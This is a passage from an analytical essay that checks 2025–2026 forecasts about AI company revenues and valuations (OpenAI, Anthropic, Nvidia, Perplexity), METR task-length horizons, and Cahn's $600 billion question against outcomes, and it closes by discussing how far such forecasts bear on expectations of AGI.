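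In late September 2026, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected it to $50 billion. The $70 billion came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, so that investors could compare the two companies. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales.

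OpenAI's own figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly where it had been two months earlier. Annualised revenue rose about three times as much as the audience had expected, so the audience was much too cautious. OpenAI was too optimistic. Hindustan Times reports that the November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. That outlook must have been a little over $60 billion.

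The same audience was much too optimistic about Nvidia, whose value it expected to be $6 trillion at the end of 2026 (median forecast). finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026) puts the value at about $3.6 trillion in early December, after a fall of roughly $2.2 trillion in seven weeks. That figure seems to predate a 7.8% drop on 4 December, which finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Dec. 4* (2026) attributes to fears of a late regulatory filing and to OpenAI's missed targets. If so, Nvidia was worth about $3.3 trillion after the drop and would have to gain about 80% by the end of the year to reach $6 trillion.

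But Nvidia was worth about $5.8 trillion in mid-October, so the audience had looked almost exactly right. Much of the fall that followed had nothing to do with AI. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia falls more than 6 per cent* (2026) reports that the company lost more than $400 billion in value within days of revelations about the private life of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned and later returned. By 20 November, during a wider fall in technology shares, the company was worth nearly $3.4 trillion, according to The Daily Jagran's *Nvidia Loses Third-Most Valuable US Company Spot*. A price on a single day is weak evidence of how well a group understands AI.

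Perplexity was the company the audience most wanted to bet against, and this choice looks poor so far. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2026, up from less than $250 million at the start of the year, according to NDTV's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas Says "Don't Talk Finances"*. Its target for the end of the year had been $750 million. These are the company's own unaudited figures, and short sellers would profit only if its share price fell, whatever happened to revenue. Newcomer reports that Srinivas told the 2026 summit he had rebuilt the company around agent software and infrastructure instead of a chatbot, so the audience may have been right to doubt the chatbot but failed to anticipate the change.

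OpenAI came second on both the audience's list of companies to buy and its list of companies to bet against, according to Heath. Its valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $1.25 trillion in its latest round, and new money explains only a small part of the increase. Anthropic, the audience's first choice to buy, rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $1.1 trillion at its listing price. The audience's first choice was a good one, but the company it was split over also did very well, and almost any large AI lab would have been a good purchase that year.

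### Sequoia's day-long tasks

In January 2026, Sequoia Capital forecast that by 2028 agents would work reliably on tasks that take an expert a full day. Whether this has already come true depends on what success rate counts as reliable.

A model succeeds less often as METR's tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. When METR first measured Anthropic's Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it put the 50% length at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% length at 27 minutes. It later raised the 50% figure to about 5 hours 20 minutes, using a larger set of tasks. Sequoia put reliable work at about 30 minutes in its essay, so the firm was probably thinking of a success rate close to 80%.

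The forecast came true almost immediately when measured at 50% success. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

The forecast is still open at 80% success. In METR's first measurement of Opus 4.5, the task length at 50% success was almost 11 times the length at 80%. If that ratio holds, 16 hours at 50% corresponds to about an hour and a half at 80%. To reach eight hours at 80%, a model would need to reach about 86 hours at 50%, which is about two and a half doublings from 16. Even at the seven months per doubling that Sequoia assumed, a model would get there in the second half of 2027, so the forecast looks likely to be right or slightly cautious.

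This will also be the first nearly direct comparison between the groups, because the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the same milestone by 2030. If a model reaches it in 2027, Sequoia will have been closer than the experts. The firm would deserve only part of the credit, because it got its date by extending METR's trend line, and the superforecasters also predicted 2028. METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can often check.

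### Cahn's revenue question

David Cahn's $600 billion question of 2024 implied that AI revenue would take a long time to justify the spending, though it wasn't strictly a forecast. So far he has been right about that. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Together, that is an annual rate of $108 billion, less than a fifth of what Cahn thought in 2024 that the industry needed. The sum mixes two accounting methods and leaves out the technology giants' own AI sales. Adding those sales would count some money twice, because the labs pay much of their revenue to cloud companies.

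Cahn's required total has also kept rising, because it follows Nvidia's sales. The table compares the total with OpenAI's annualised revenue at about the same time.

| | Revenue the industry needs each year | OpenAI's annualised revenue | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | $600 billion | $3.4 billion | 176 |
| June 2025 | $840 billion | $10 billion | 84 |
| Second half of 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $50 billion | 30 |

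The gap has more than doubled in dollars but shrunk by more than four fifths relative to OpenAI's revenue, which grew about 15-fold while the requirement grew 2.5-fold. Anyone who took Cahn's question as a reason to expect disappointing sales was badly wrong, but those who took it as a warning that spending would keep exceeding sales were right. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times. That equals 15 years of its revenue at the present rate.

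### From near forecasts to AGI

A forecaster can be right about revenue for reasons unrelated to AGI. Digital Equipment Corporation was right that XCON would save it money, though XCON was nowhere near human-level intelligence. An investor who predicted that OpenAI would reach $50 billion only had to foresee that many people and companies would pay for a good assistant.

Benchmarks are closer to the subject, but scores can rise quickly whether or not AGI is close. Suppose two people each give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and both think a big jump in benchmark scores would be 90% likely if AGI were that close. The first thinks labs can train models to do well on almost any test, so she gives the jump a 60% chance even if AGI is further away. The second thinks only something close to general intelligence could produce the jump, so she gives it a 20% chance in that case. After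 the jump, the first should raise her estimate of AGI within ten years to 27%, and the second should raise hers to 53%. They now disagree because they have different views of what the tests measure, and a better record of predicting test scores can't settle that. The Turing test is a similar case. Many people treated it for decades as the mark of a thinking machine, but few researchers changed their minds about AGI when GPT-4.5 passed a version of it.

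If the expert panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro because its members misjudge the general pace of AI, their AGI date of 2050 is probably too late as well. If they only failed to foresee how hard labs would train models on programming, the date could still be about right. The AI Impacts surveys are slight evidence that a single correction wouldn't suit every forecast. Compared with those surveyed in 2016, researchers in the 2022 and 2023 surveys expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers sooner, but truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later.
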